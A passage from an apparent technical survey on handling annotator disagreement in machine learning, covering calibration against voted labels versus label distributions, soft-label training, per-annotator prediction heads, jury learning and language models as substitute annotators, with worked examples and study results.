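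The model made many mistakes and was too confident about them. Temperature scaling, with a high temperature of 5.5, reduced its ECE from 23.75 to 2.99 points. But the average distance between its probabilities and the judges' votes (the distribution error, here on a scale of 0 to 100) rose from 26.23 to 36.60. Scaling lowered the model's confidence to match how often it was right, but the judges mostly agreed with each other, so the less confident probabilities were further from their votes. On the 112 split votes alone, the distance fell from 41.03 to 28.28. Xu and colleagues doubt that even this was a real improvement, since the scaling had flattened nearly all the probabilities.

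This is the reverse of the three-cluster example, where a competent model became more certain than the annotators. Here a weak model became less certain than the judges. In both cases the adjustment matched the model's confidence to its rate of agreement with the majority, as intended.

For a yes/no question, temperature scaling also can't change which items a model is more confident about, because it divides every score by the same number. A model that is most confident about the comments that divide people will still be most confident about them afterwards. Baan and colleagues found a related limit on ChaosNLI. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average distribution error only from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer very bad forecasts but also fewer nearly perfect ones. They also used 20 of the hundred votes on each item to predict all hundred, which produced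 far fewer large errors than RoBERTa did before or after scaling. This comparison slightly favors the 20 votes, because they are among the hundred being predicted.

Simple recalibration works better when nearly every item is contested. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) used 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators had graded for the severity of cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. On this dataset and two others, about abuse and irony, adjusting an existing model's probabilities towards the label distributions achieved most of the available improvement without retraining. When annotators disagree about almost every item, lowering an overconfident model's confidence on all of them usually brings its probabilities closer to the distribution of their labels. The same change did harm in the court data, where disagreement was rare.

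### Lists of possible diagnoses

Some systems express uncertainty as a list of labels instead of a percentage. Conformal prediction is a method for building lists that contain the right label with a chosen probability. To aim for 73%, a researcher takes a set of labelled cases, looks up the score the model gave to the right label in each, and finds the threshold that 73% of those scores reach. For a new case, the list includes every label whose score reaches the threshold. The guarantee holds however accurate the model is, provided that the new cases resemble the labelled ones. But if the "right" labels were chosen by vote, the guarantee is only that the list will contain the label that won the vote with the chosen probability.

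Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, using 1,949 dermatology cases with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought plausible in each case, and the researchers turned the rankings into weights that add up to 1. If one condition has a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, a list that contains only the first includes the voted label but covers only 60% of expert opinion. Lists designed to include 73% of voted labels covered 62% of expert opinion on average.

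The researchers' solution resembles the random votes of Tao and colleagues. For each labelled case, they drew ten labels at random in proportion to the experts' weights and used all of them to set the threshold. The lists then covered 73% of expert opinion on average, but grew from an average of 2.66 conditions to 4.57. Drawing several labels per case also weakens the mathematical guarantee, to 46% in this example, although a more elaborate version of the method nearly restores it.

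A doctor may find a list of four or five conditions less convenient, but the shorter lists were short partly because they left out conditions that some dermatologists considered likely. Stutz and colleagues are explicit that neither kind of list comes with a guarantee about the patient's actual disease. Confirming the disease would usually have required invasive and expensive tests, so their guarantee concerns what experts would say.

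### Accuracy scores have the same weakness

A model that always picks the label that won the vote is 100% accurate, even if 40% of people object to many of its decisions. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to calculate how many people would agree with a model's decisions, without counting annotators' accidental errors as disagreement.

A person's primary label is the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same item repeatedly. Some datasets include repeated questions, which can be used to estimate how often an answer differs from the primary label. If each answer to a yes/no question has probability p of differing from it, two answers from the same person will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). People contradicted themselves 29% of the time when judging the toxicity of comments that closely divided annotators, so p is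 about 17.6%.

Annotators sometimes slip and give a label other than their primary one, which pulls the vote towards an even split. If q is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" and p is the chance of a slip, the expected share of "toxic" votes is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. When six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, setting this expected share to 0.6 gives a q of about 65%. Gordon and colleagues make this correction for every item, then compare the model's decision with many people's primary labels instead of a single label chosen by vote.

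They applied the method to a large dataset of toxic comments, on which the best models scored about 0.95 for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Even a hypothetical model that always predicted the voted label scored 0.73 after the correction. Such a model would agree with people's primary labels 79.5% of the time on an adult-content task, 91.1% on CIFAR-10H's photographs, and 99.7% on deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses.

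Gordon and colleagues describe these figures as the highest that any classifier could reach. That is true of the percentages, since no single decision can agree with more people than the majority's choice does, but the 0.73 assumes a model that only sorts comments into two groups. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who object to them would score higher. The correction for slips is also approximate. On 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times, it brought the accuracy score about 27% closer to the figure based on each person's most frequent answer. Still, the contrast between toxicity and word meanings is much too large for slips to explain.

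### When 60% agreement is nearly certain

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to using the share of annotators who choose an answer as a standard for how confident a model should be in it. In an example based on a survey of American adults, they suppose that 80% of people say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% aren't sure. A model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't assign a 10% probability to a flat Earth just because 10% of people believe in it.

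The share of judges who chose an answer can be a misleading estimate of the probability that it is correct, even when the majority is right. Condorcet's argument shows why. Suppose that a hundred judges answer a factual yes/no question, each is right 60% of the time independently of the others, and either answer is equally likely at the outset. If 60 say yes and 40 say no, the odds in favour of yes are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to one, so a model that reports 60% gives far too low a probability. If ten judges split six to four, the share is the same, but the odds are only 2.25 to one, a probability of about 69%.

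The calculation depends on judges being independent and better than chance, and earlier sections gave reasons to doubt both. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that the wisdom of crowds applies only in some domains. But their main point holds even if the majority can't be trusted. If most people have the same misconception, the share of votes is again the wrong probability, this time because it is too high.

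They single out the 2022 paper by Baan and colleagues for confusing the share of annotators who choose an answer with the probability that the answer is correct. The criticism is partly fair, because the paper starts from the question of whether a model's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong, but proposes a measure of how well the model predicts people's votes. However, its argument concerns tasks that have no single correct label. If there is no fact about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, then neither answer has a probability of being correct, and the 70% can't be a wrong estimate of one.

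Two years later, Baan and colleagues themselves separated the two ideas. If a model gives every label the same probability, that could mean that all the answers are plausible or that we shouldn't trust the prediction. One set of probabilities can't express both. They would use the probabilities to describe how people's answers vary and measure the risk of error separately, for example by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes, or by training several models and seeing where they disagree.

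Wagner and Abend suggest that a language model should state a probability as part of its answer, so that it can specify what the probability refers to. Current models may not do this well. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' stated confidence with how much five people's politeness ratings varied on each of 498 requests. The correlation was never stronger than 0.14, and wherever it was statistically significant, the models were slightly more confident about the requests that divided people more. Asking models directly to forecast people's ratings might work better, since a model's confidence in its own answer isn't such a forecast.

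### Choosing a standard

Which standard is appropriate depends on the question that the label answers:

| Question | What a confidence of 70% should mean | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Which species is this bird? | A 70% chance that the named species is correct | Verified identifications, or the votes of a reliable panel if there are none |
| Will the court find a violation? | A 70% chance that most of the judges will | The court's decisions |
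| Does this comment break the platform's rule? | A 70% chance that it does | Decisions by people trained to apply the rule |
| Do people find this comment offensive? | 70% of a named group do | The label distribution from that group |

Voted-label calibration is right for the court, because the majority's decision is the outcome. A lawyer estimating the chance of winning should prefer the temperature-scaled model of Xu and colleagues, even though its probabilities are further from the judges' votes. For the bird, the voted label is a substitute for the truth and is only as reliable as the panel that produced it. Annotator calibration fits the last question, but only for the group that supplied the votes.

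The platform's rule is the hardest case. Baan and colleagues say that when a project asks annotators to apply one set of criteria, the data by definition contain no uncertainty about the label, so agreement with a single label is a fair test. But written criteria may not be enough to produce agreement. The five annotators who graded the Instagram comments for Bisharat and colleagues had a rubric with examples, but all five agreed on fewer than one comment in twenty. A platform in that position has to decide who settles the disputed cases before anyone can say whether a model's 70% is correct.

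## Training on the spread of labels

If a project has kept the individual votes, it can use them to train a model to report how people's judgments are split. It does this with soft labels, which record the share of votes for each option, instead of a single label chosen by vote. This is an alternative to correcting the model's confidence after training.

### The penalty on a seven-to-three comment

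Take the comment that seven annotators called abusive and three did not. Soft-label training handles it in four steps:

1. Divide each count by the number of annotators, which gives a target of 0.7 for "abusive" and 0.3 for "not abusive".
2. Let the model read the comment and give "abusive" some probability s.
3. Calculate the cross-entropy between the target and the prediction, −0.7 ln s − 0.3 ln(1 − s).
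4. Adjust the model slightly to lower that penalty, and move on to the next comments.

The choice of target changes which prediction the penalty favours:

| Model's probability of "abusive" | Penalty with the soft label | Penalty with the voted label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.01 |

Nearly all of the 1.39 comes from the three dissenters, whose answer the model gave a probability of only 0.01 (0.3 × −ln 0.01 = 1.38). With a soft label, the penalty is lowest when the prediction is 0.7, whereas with a voted label it keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1.

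Even the perfect prediction has a penalty of 0.61, which is the entropy of the vote in natural-log units. Many papers subtract this amount and call the result the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) points out that the two versions train the same model, because the entropy of the votes doesn't depend on the model.

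Repeating an item once per vote gives the same result in software that accepts only one label per item. Entering the comment ten times, seven times as "abusive" and three times as "not abusive", gives a total penalty of −7 ln s − 3 ln(1 − s). That is ten times the soft-label penalty, so it is lowest at the same value of s. The two methods differ slightly in practice. With repetition, a comment with twenty votes counts twice as much as one with ten unless the project adjusts the weights, and training is a little noisier because the copies reach the model at different times. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) reports that a large comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues in 2025 found that these two simple methods outperformed more complex ones.

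Label smoothing uses the same formula and softens every voted label by the same amount. It discourages extreme confidence and requires no extra votes, but the model can't learn from it which comments divide people. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) cites evidence that smoothing makes a model's confidence less useful for deciding which of its answers to set aside.

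Different ways of turning votes into a soft label can give very different targets. Softmax, a common alternative to shares, raises e to the power of each vote count and divides each result by their sum. It never gives a label a probability of zero, but it turns a seven-to-three vote into 98% and 2%. Dawid and Skene's method gives the probability that each label is the true one, and for the same vote among ten fairly accurate annotators, the majority label's probability would also be close to 100%. Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, tried four methods on four language tasks, testing each model on data from a different source than its training data. Softmax worked well for textual inference and for finding causal claims in medical text but badly for toxicity, where plain shares also did worse than Dawid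 and Skene's probabilities. Combining the methods, by averaging or otherwise, was more dependable than using any single one. The 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues had likewise found no method that was best for every task.

### Fifty judgements of each photograph

Much of the interest in soft labels goes back to CIFAR-10H, the collection of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 judgements each. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues created it for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) by paying 2,571 crowdworkers $1.50 each to sort 200 pictures into ten categories. They chose these photographs partly because the images are only 32 pixels wide. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs of clearly different things, so those would have produced little variation to learn from.

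The researchers trained eight kinds of neural network, once on the collection's original single labels and once on the shares of people who chose each category. They then tested the networks on new pictures, some quite unlike the training images, such as zebras that the networks were supposed to call horses.

| Test pictures | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, single labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
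|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Least similar | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Networks trained on the votes were only slightly more accurate, but their cross-entropy against the official single labels was substantially lower. They therefore gave better probabilities even when judged by the labels the other networks had been trained on. They were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Their second choices also matched people's second choices about 5% more often.

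Peterson and colleagues also tried soft labels that didn't come from people, and the resulting networks matched human uncertainty less well. This suggests that the benefit didn't come from softness alone.

It is harder to rule out that some of the gain in accuracy came from corrected labels. Fifty people can correct a mistake in the original label, so a network trained on the share of people who chose each label gets more accurate labels as well as softer ones. A majority vote of the same fifty people would also have produced any gain that came from these corrections.

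### Corrected labels and softer labels

Pavlovic and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these effects, using two sets of digit images. One was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the other contained blends of two digits that a computer had generated and labelled. An average of six new annotators judged each image, and the researchers trained three small networks on the original labels, the new voted labels and the new soft labels. Comparing the results for the original and voted labels shows the effect of correcting labels, and comparing those for the voted and soft labels shows the effect of softening them.

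On the blended digits, the new majority disagreed with the computer's label for about a third of the images. For images the annotators labeled unanimously, correcting the labels raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points, and softening them added another 4 to 7. For contested images, correction added only 1 to 4 points and softening 4 to 6. On MNIST, where the original labels were reliable, correction made almost no difference, while softening raised accuracy on contested images by 1 to 5 points.

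When all annotators agree on an image, its soft and voted labels are identical. Networks trained on soft labels still did better on these images, so they must have learned something useful for them from the contested images.

The effect on probabilities was larger. For the most capable of the three networks, the KL divergence of its predictions from the annotators' label shares on contested MNIST images was 1.66 after training on voted labels and 0.67 after training on soft labels. On images where the annotators were unanimous, it was about 0.18 with either kind of label. Averaging over all the images would have hidden much of this difference.

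These are tiny networks that classify digits, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming similar results for natural photographs, medical images or language. Digit annotators mostly report what they can see, while people labeling irony or abuse also apply their own standards, which a model may not be able to infer from the text.

### Mixed results on text

In the Learning With Disagreements shared task, research teams compete to predict how annotators will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which fifteen teams took part. Its four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and textual inference.

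The organisers stopped scoring teams by cross-entropy, citing earlier work on its counterintuitive properties. For unordered labels they used the Manhattan distance, which is twice the distribution error that Baan and colleagues proposed. For the seven-to-three comment, a prediction of 0.99 would score 0.58 and a perfect prediction of 0.7 would score 0. For ratings on a scale they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to match people's ratings. A model that predicts 5 when people say 6 is therefore penalised less than one that predicts 1.

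On the irony dataset, with 18,778 exchanges in nine languages, the best system scored 0.42, where lower is better. A baseline that gave every item the most frequent distribution scored 0.52. The gap was wider on the inference items, at 0.23 against 0.60. Three of the nine systems the organisers describe ranked below this baseline overall, but one of the three had entered only the inference part.

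Much of the error behind the best system's poor irony score may be chance variation in the panels, since most of those items have only about five votes. If 70% of the public would call a reply ironic, a perfect forecast of 70% would still be, on average, 0.35 away from the shares in a panel of five.

The top three teams predicted each annotator's answer and then added the answers up. Another team trained directly on the shares, using the competition's distance measure as its penalty, and tied for first place on irony. The competition shows that models can learn something about how people's answers split, at least when the same annotators appear in the training and test data, as they did here. It didn't compare soft labels with voted ones, so its results don't show how much the soft labels contributed.

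Soft labels can also improve a model's probabilities without improving its decisions. For *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three annotators mark emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. A model trained on the share of annotators who marked each emotion predicted those shares better than a model trained on single yes/no labels, with a cross-entropy of 0.58 against 0.68. But it had a worse F1 score, which penalizes both missed emotions and false alarms, at 0.589 against 0.616.

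The yes/no labels, however, marked an emotion as present if at least one annotator had chosen it, rather than a majority. The model trained on them learned to predict whether anyone would choose the emotion, so its probabilities were bound to be too high as estimates of the share of annotators who would. One annotator also labelled only 184 of the sentences, so a typical sentence had about two opinions, and the researchers trained each model only once.

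*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) reports an apparently stronger result. At least three people judged whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. On 149 tweets set aside for testing, a model trained on voted labels found 60.8% of the enthymemes, and one trained on soft labels found 70.6%.

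Those percentages correspond to 31 and 36 of 51 tweets, an improvement of five. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, the share found fell slightly, from 67.1% to 64.8%, though overall accuracy rose. The soft labels were Dawid and Skene's probabilities rather than vote shares, and the researchers changed the penalty formula at the same time. They call the experiment preliminary and acknowledge that it doesn't isolate the contribution of disagreement.

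Inoshita and Ueno didn't find the expected gain from soft labels when they trained models on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people using 28 emotion categories. They measured the distance between the models' probabilities and the annotators' shares on a scale from 0 to 1. Three standard methods scored 0.516 to 0.524 with voted labels and 0.528 to 0.538 with soft labels, which is slightly worse. A fourth method, which averages the predictions of 30 sampled versions of the model, scored about 0.49 with either kind of label, so its advantage over the other three didn't depend on soft labels.

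A few votes spread over 28 categories give little information about disagreement, and the researchers trained only the final layer of each model, which may have limited what it could learn. Kang and Mussmann studied a different use of votes. They kept the voted label but gave lopsided votes more weight in training, so that a comment with a ten-to-zero vote had about 3.5 times the weight of one with a seven-to-three vote. This reduced weighted errors by 14.5% on photographs of injured turkeys, increased them by 6.6% on photographs of plants (where a language model's ratings stood in for votes) and made little difference for toxic comments. The clearest benefit came in artificial data where the weights were easy to predict from the features. If the same holds for soft labels, they will help most where disagreement can be predicted from the item itself.

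### Asking annotators how sure they are

A vote records which answer an annotator preferred, but not by how much. Suppose ten annotators each think there is a 70% chance that a blurred photograph shows a cat. All ten will vote "cat", and the soft label will be 100% cat. If they each give a probability instead, the average will be 70%.

Suppose seven of ten annotators are certain that a comment is abusive and three are certain that it isn't. Their probabilities average 70%, the same as if all ten were 70% sure of what a blurred photograph shows. Votes measure disagreement between people, while stated probabilities also capture each person's doubt. Averaging the probabilities mixes the two, so a project that needs to distinguish a blurred photograph from a divisive comment has to keep the individual answers.

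Pavlovic and colleagues note from research in psychology that people aren't very good at putting numbers on their doubts. Ticking every label that might apply is easier, but survey research suggests that annotators tend to stop at the first plausible one. The researchers therefore asked annotators about each of the ten digits in turn and let them answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

To build a soft label, they counted "yes" as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, then scaled each person's answers to add up to 1. Someone who says yes to the label 7 and is unsure about the label 1 contributes 67% to 7 and 33% to 1. The image's soft label is the average of all its annotators' scaled answers. Counting "unsure" as 1 instead, which would split that person's contribution equally between 7 and 1, produced similar models.

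For MNIST images, an average of 14% of annotators were unsure about at least one digit, compared with 42% for the blended digits. Training on these soft labels also made the networks less confident on roughly the same images that annotators were unsure about. For the most capable network on MNIST, the correlation between its confidence and the share of unsure annotators was −0.70, compared with −0.47 after training on voted labels. Differing standards affect this method too, because some people say "unsure" much more readily than others.

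An emotion's intensity is different from a reader's certainty about it, because a reader can be certain that a sentence is only mildly sad. Ohman and Koufakou's annotators scored each emotion they chose from 0 to 10 for intensity. Weighting the votes by these scores brought the model's probabilities closer to its targets when the researchers included all three annotators, but not when they left out the one who had labelled few sentences.

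### Three votes or fifty

With three annotators, the share who choose a label can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If 70% of the public would call a comment abusive, a panel of three will be unanimous for "abusive" 34% of the time, and the soft label will then show no uncertainty.

This matters less for training than it seems. The shares are too high for some comments and too low for others, but they average 70% over many comments of the same kind. A model that learns what those comments have in common can still predict 70%, as long as it doesn't memorise each panel's result.

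Entropy doesn't average out in this way. Three votes have an entropy of 0.92 bits if they split and 0 if they don't, and small panels miss too much of the disagreement. The average estimate therefore falls short of the true value, which for a 70% share is 0.88 bits:

| Annotators per comment | Average entropy of the votes, in bits |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.80 |

Labelling more comments with three votes each makes the figure of 0.58 more precise but doesn't correct it. Inoshita gives the usual approximation for the shortfall, (K − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits, where K is the number of labels annotators actually use and n is the number of annotators. The shortfall grows with the number of labels, and can reach about 1 bit for emotions judged by three people.

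The available corrections give different results when there are few votes, which is one reason Inoshita's estimates of unavoidable error varied so much. They ranged from 38% to an impossible 103% of one emotion classifier's error. The only claim that held up in every check was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable. Anyone who reports that a model has reached the limit set by human disagreement should therefore say how they estimated that limit.

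On a fixed budget, collecting more votes per item usually means labeling fewer items. Suppose a project can afford 1,000 votes, and its model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of comment, one that 90% of people find abusive and one that 50% do. With one vote on each of 1,000 comments, the estimate of the 70% average has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. With ten votes on each of 100 comments, the standard error is 2.4 points, because the estimate depends more on which comments the project happened to pick.

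This favours more items for training, if new items are easy to find. The photograph results fit this pattern, since fifty votes per image raised accuracy within the collection by one point, while networks trained on its usual 50,000 images with one label each were already close to perfect. Pavlovic and colleagues also found clear benefits with six annotators per image, but didn't test other numbers on the same images. Cheng and Duchi's simulation favoured larger panels for a fixed total of 640,000 votes, but it trained on voted labels and its annotators were designed to break the model's assumptions.

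Test data need repeated votes on the same comment, because single votes can't show how much people disagree about it. If a thousand comments get one vote each and 700 of the votes are "abusive", each comment might divide people seven to three, or everyone might find 700 of them abusive and nobody the other 300. Kohli estimates that models need 20 to 50 annotators per item to learn which items divide people most, which is a reason to collect more votes on some training items as well. A sensible budget might cover one or two votes on most training items and twenty or more on a smaller set.

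### Language models as substitute annotators

A cheaper option is to ask a language model for the missing distribution of labels. Wang and Li (*Beyond Hard Labels*, 2026) asked three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, to give a probability for each possible label. They compared these probabilities with people's votes on whether news sentences were factual or opinionated and whether online comments were hate speech.

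In all six comparisons, the model's probabilities were closer to the vote shares than its single preferred label was. For Claude Sonnet 5 on the news sentences, the distance was 0.13 for the probabilities and 0.26 for the single label. When the models called a sentence factual or an opinion, higher probabilities tended to go with larger shares of human votes. This pattern did not appear for sentences they called mixed, where a forecast of disagreement might have been most useful.

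Wang and Li then used the probabilities in statistical analyses, such as estimating how the rate of hate speech differs between websites. On their own, the probabilities gave smaller errors than single labels in only five of nine cases. They gave smaller errors in all nine once the researchers corrected them with a few hundred human judgements.

The simplest correction measures a model's average error on a sample labeled by people and adjusts the estimate for the full set by that amount. Suppose a model's probabilities of hate speech average 60% over 1,000 comments. People label a random 100 of these and call 68% hateful, while the model's average for the same 100 is 61%. The model is 7 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 67%. With this correction, using probabilities instead of single labels reduced the error by 3% to 21%. The target was the label most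 people had chosen, so this result shows that the probabilities contain useful information, but not that they can replace a panel's votes.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Kang and Mussmann had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, rate its confidence on comments and turkey photographs that people had already judged. Its ratings correlated only weakly with how lopsided the human votes were (0.09 for the comments and 0.25 for the photographs). In Pavlovic and colleagues' experiment, the label distributions for the blended digits came from an older and much simpler model. Networks learned those distributions easily, but their confidence then had almost no relation to how unsure people were.

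Language models do better when they have human votes to learn from. The two leading teams in the shared task gave their models examples of each annotator's earlier answers. Another team had a language model write 128 explanations for each inference item, grouped the ones that agreed, and used the spread of the groups to help predict the vote. That team tied for first place on the inference dataset, with a distance of 0.31 against 0.60 for the simple baseline. Its method also needed human votes to learn how disagreement among explanations relates to disagreement among people.

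## Modelling individual annotators and groups

A label distribution shows how many annotators disagreed, but not who they were. Suppose two comments each get seven votes for "abusive" and three for "not abusive". The three dissenters on the first comment have nothing obvious in common. The second comment contains a phrase that one community uses as banter, and the three dissenters are the only members of that community on the panel. A model trained on soft labels gets a target of 70% "abusive" for both comments. For the second, that figure describes neither group, because the vote split entirely by community membership. The figure also depends on who was recruited, since a panel with five people from each group would probably have split evenly.

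One such vote is weak evidence that the groups differ. Even if membership made no difference, the three dissenters would be the three members in one of every 120 votes that split seven to three, on average, or about eight in a thousand. Finding out whether groups differ requires a record of who cast each vote, with the same people labelling many items.

### Whose judgements the voted label represents

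Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how closely each annotator agreed with the voted labels in three datasets that identify the annotator behind each vote. On their scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The datasets cover hate speech (18 annotators), sentiment (1,481 annotators) and six emotions (82 annotators), for a total of eight yes/no tasks.

Voted labels for joy matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had agreement scores below 0.3 with the voted labels, and about a third of the sentiment annotators also had very low agreement. Some of these annotators may have been careless. Each sentiment annotator judged only about 40 texts, so their individual scores are imprecise.

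The sentiment dataset also records annotators' backgrounds. White annotators had an average agreement of 0.42 with the voted labels, and Black annotators 0.37. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences between men and women and between political groups were not. But the published test appears to use about 2,390 scores, which is more than the number of annotators, so the result needs rechecking. Agreement varied far more within each group than between them, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Black annotator would agree with the voted labels more than a randomly chosen White annotator about 45% of the time.

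Comparing groups is easier when everyone judges the same items. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part, 123 people in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers recruited them to balance age and ethnic groups, and later removed 19 of them for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. In a second part, 60 to 70 annotators from India and the United States judged each of 990 conversations.

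A trust and safety expert also labelled the 350 conversations. The expert disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them, nearly always by calling a conversation unsafe when the crowd called it safe. The annotators' backgrounds can be used to compare each group with the expert, but the groups are small. After the removals, 22 Latine annotators remained. If 70% of them call a conversation safe, the margin of error for the wider group is about 19 percentage points. Averaging over 350 conversations reduces some noise, but the results still depend on the same 22 people. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that their categories simplify the population and that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error.

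### One prediction head per annotator

If annotators apply consistent standards, a model can try to learn each person's. Voting can hide that consistency. Two comments may contain the same insult, but if most of one panel minds it and most of the other doesn't, the voted labels contradict each other. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, therefore predict every annotator's label separately:

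1. A language model reads the comment and turns it into a list of 768 numbers. All annotators share this part of the network.
2. Each annotator has a small final layer, called a head, which turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label.
3. In training, only the heads of people who judged the comment count towards the penalty. Their errors adjust both the heads and the shared network.
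4. For a new comment, every head makes a prediction. If the project needs one label, it takes the majority of these predictions.

The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, using 18 annotators' judgements of whether each post was hate speech. Measured against the voted labels, the majority vote of the heads had an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary model trained on voted labels. The model with multiple heads took 22 minutes to train, only about two minutes longer than the ordinary model. Separate models for each annotator took 158 minutes to train and scored 53.5, probably because each model saw only one person's labels.

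Disagreement between the heads can also serve as a measure of uncertainty. Davani and colleagues multiply the share of heads that predict "hateful" by the share that don't. The result ranges from 0 when all the heads agree to 0.25 when they split evenly. It tracked disagreement among the annotators more closely than two standard measures of a single model's uncertainty. It averaged 0.049 on posts where the model matched the voted label and 0.170 where it didn't, equivalent to roughly one and four dissenting heads out of 18. A separate model trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well, so the heads may be unnecessary if a project only has to identify posts that people disagree about.

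Each annotator's head needs enough examples to learn from. In the emotion data, some annotators had never marked a particular emotion in the training set. The model with heads scored higher than the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed annotators with 1,000 or fewer judgements, it scored higher on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

### Abstaining when people would disagree

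A system that can predict disagreement can decline to answer and send the comment to a person. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) combines an ordinary model trained on voted labels with a second model that estimates how people's labels would be distributed. The system abstains if the two models' estimates are far apart. For example, the first model might give "abusive" a probability of 95% when the second estimates that 60% of people would choose that label. The distance is 0.35, so a system with a threshold of 0.2 would abstain.

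If both models output 55%, the distance between them is zero even though the comment still divides people. The researchers therefore add the entropy of the first model's probabilities to that distance, which makes the system more likely to abstain on such comments.

For textual inference, the second model was trained on ChaosNLI, which has a hundred judgements per item. When the system was set to match the voted label on 90% of the items it answered, it answered 36% of the test set. When it instead abstained whenever the ordinary model's confidence was low, it answered only 8%. The test set had just 312 items.

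No hate speech dataset had that many judgements per item, so Khurana and colleagues modelled 24 annotators who had each judged more than 2,000 posts. The method did no better overall than the simple confidence threshold on posts from the original datasets. It did better on three unfamiliar datasets, but they report results for whichever set of annotators worked best on each, which somewhat overstates the method's performance.

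### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets a model's user decide whose predicted judgements count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 social media comments that annotators had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each comment had five ratings, and most of the 17,280 annotators had rated only about 20 comments. The model therefore uses other annotators' ratings to help predict each person's, much as a film recommendation system does. It predicts a rating from the comment's text, the annotator's identity and the groups they belong to.

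The user then allocates twelve jury seats, for instance by reserving four for women or six for conservatives. The system draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 randomly drawn juries and reports the median result.

Take the comment containing a community's banter. Suppose that the predicted ratings average 0.35 for members of the community and 1.55 for everyone else, and that a jury average of at least 1 counts as toxic. Each seat that goes to a member lowers the jury's average by 0.1:

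| Seats for community members | Average predicted rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 1.55 | toxic |
| 4 of 12 | 1.15 | toxic |
| 5 of 12 | 1.05 | toxic |
| 6 of 12 | 0.95 | not toxic |
| 12 of 12 | 0.35 | not toxic |

The predictions for each person are the same in every row. Gordon and colleagues also search for a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict. Starting from four community members, adding two more reverses it. The evenly divided jury's verdict also depends on which individuals fill the seats. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 around their group's average, about four in ten juries with that composition would still find the comment toxic. The system shows users this variation along with the verdict.

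The composition can also depend on the comment. In one of the researchers' examples, a news-sharing site reserves four seats for women when an article is about women's rights and gives those seats to other groups for other topics.

On comments the model hadn't seen, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which gives each comment one rating for everybody, was off by 0.90. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. All the annotators had rated other comments in the training data, so these figures don't measure how well the model would predict a new person's ratings.

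The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of the results. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and the juries reversed the ordinary classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments. Some of these reversals may have come from better predictions rather than the choice of jurors, because the comparison changed both.

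### A test on hateful and offensive posts

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (June 2026) tested whether keeping annotators' disagreement helps on contested posts. They used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts.

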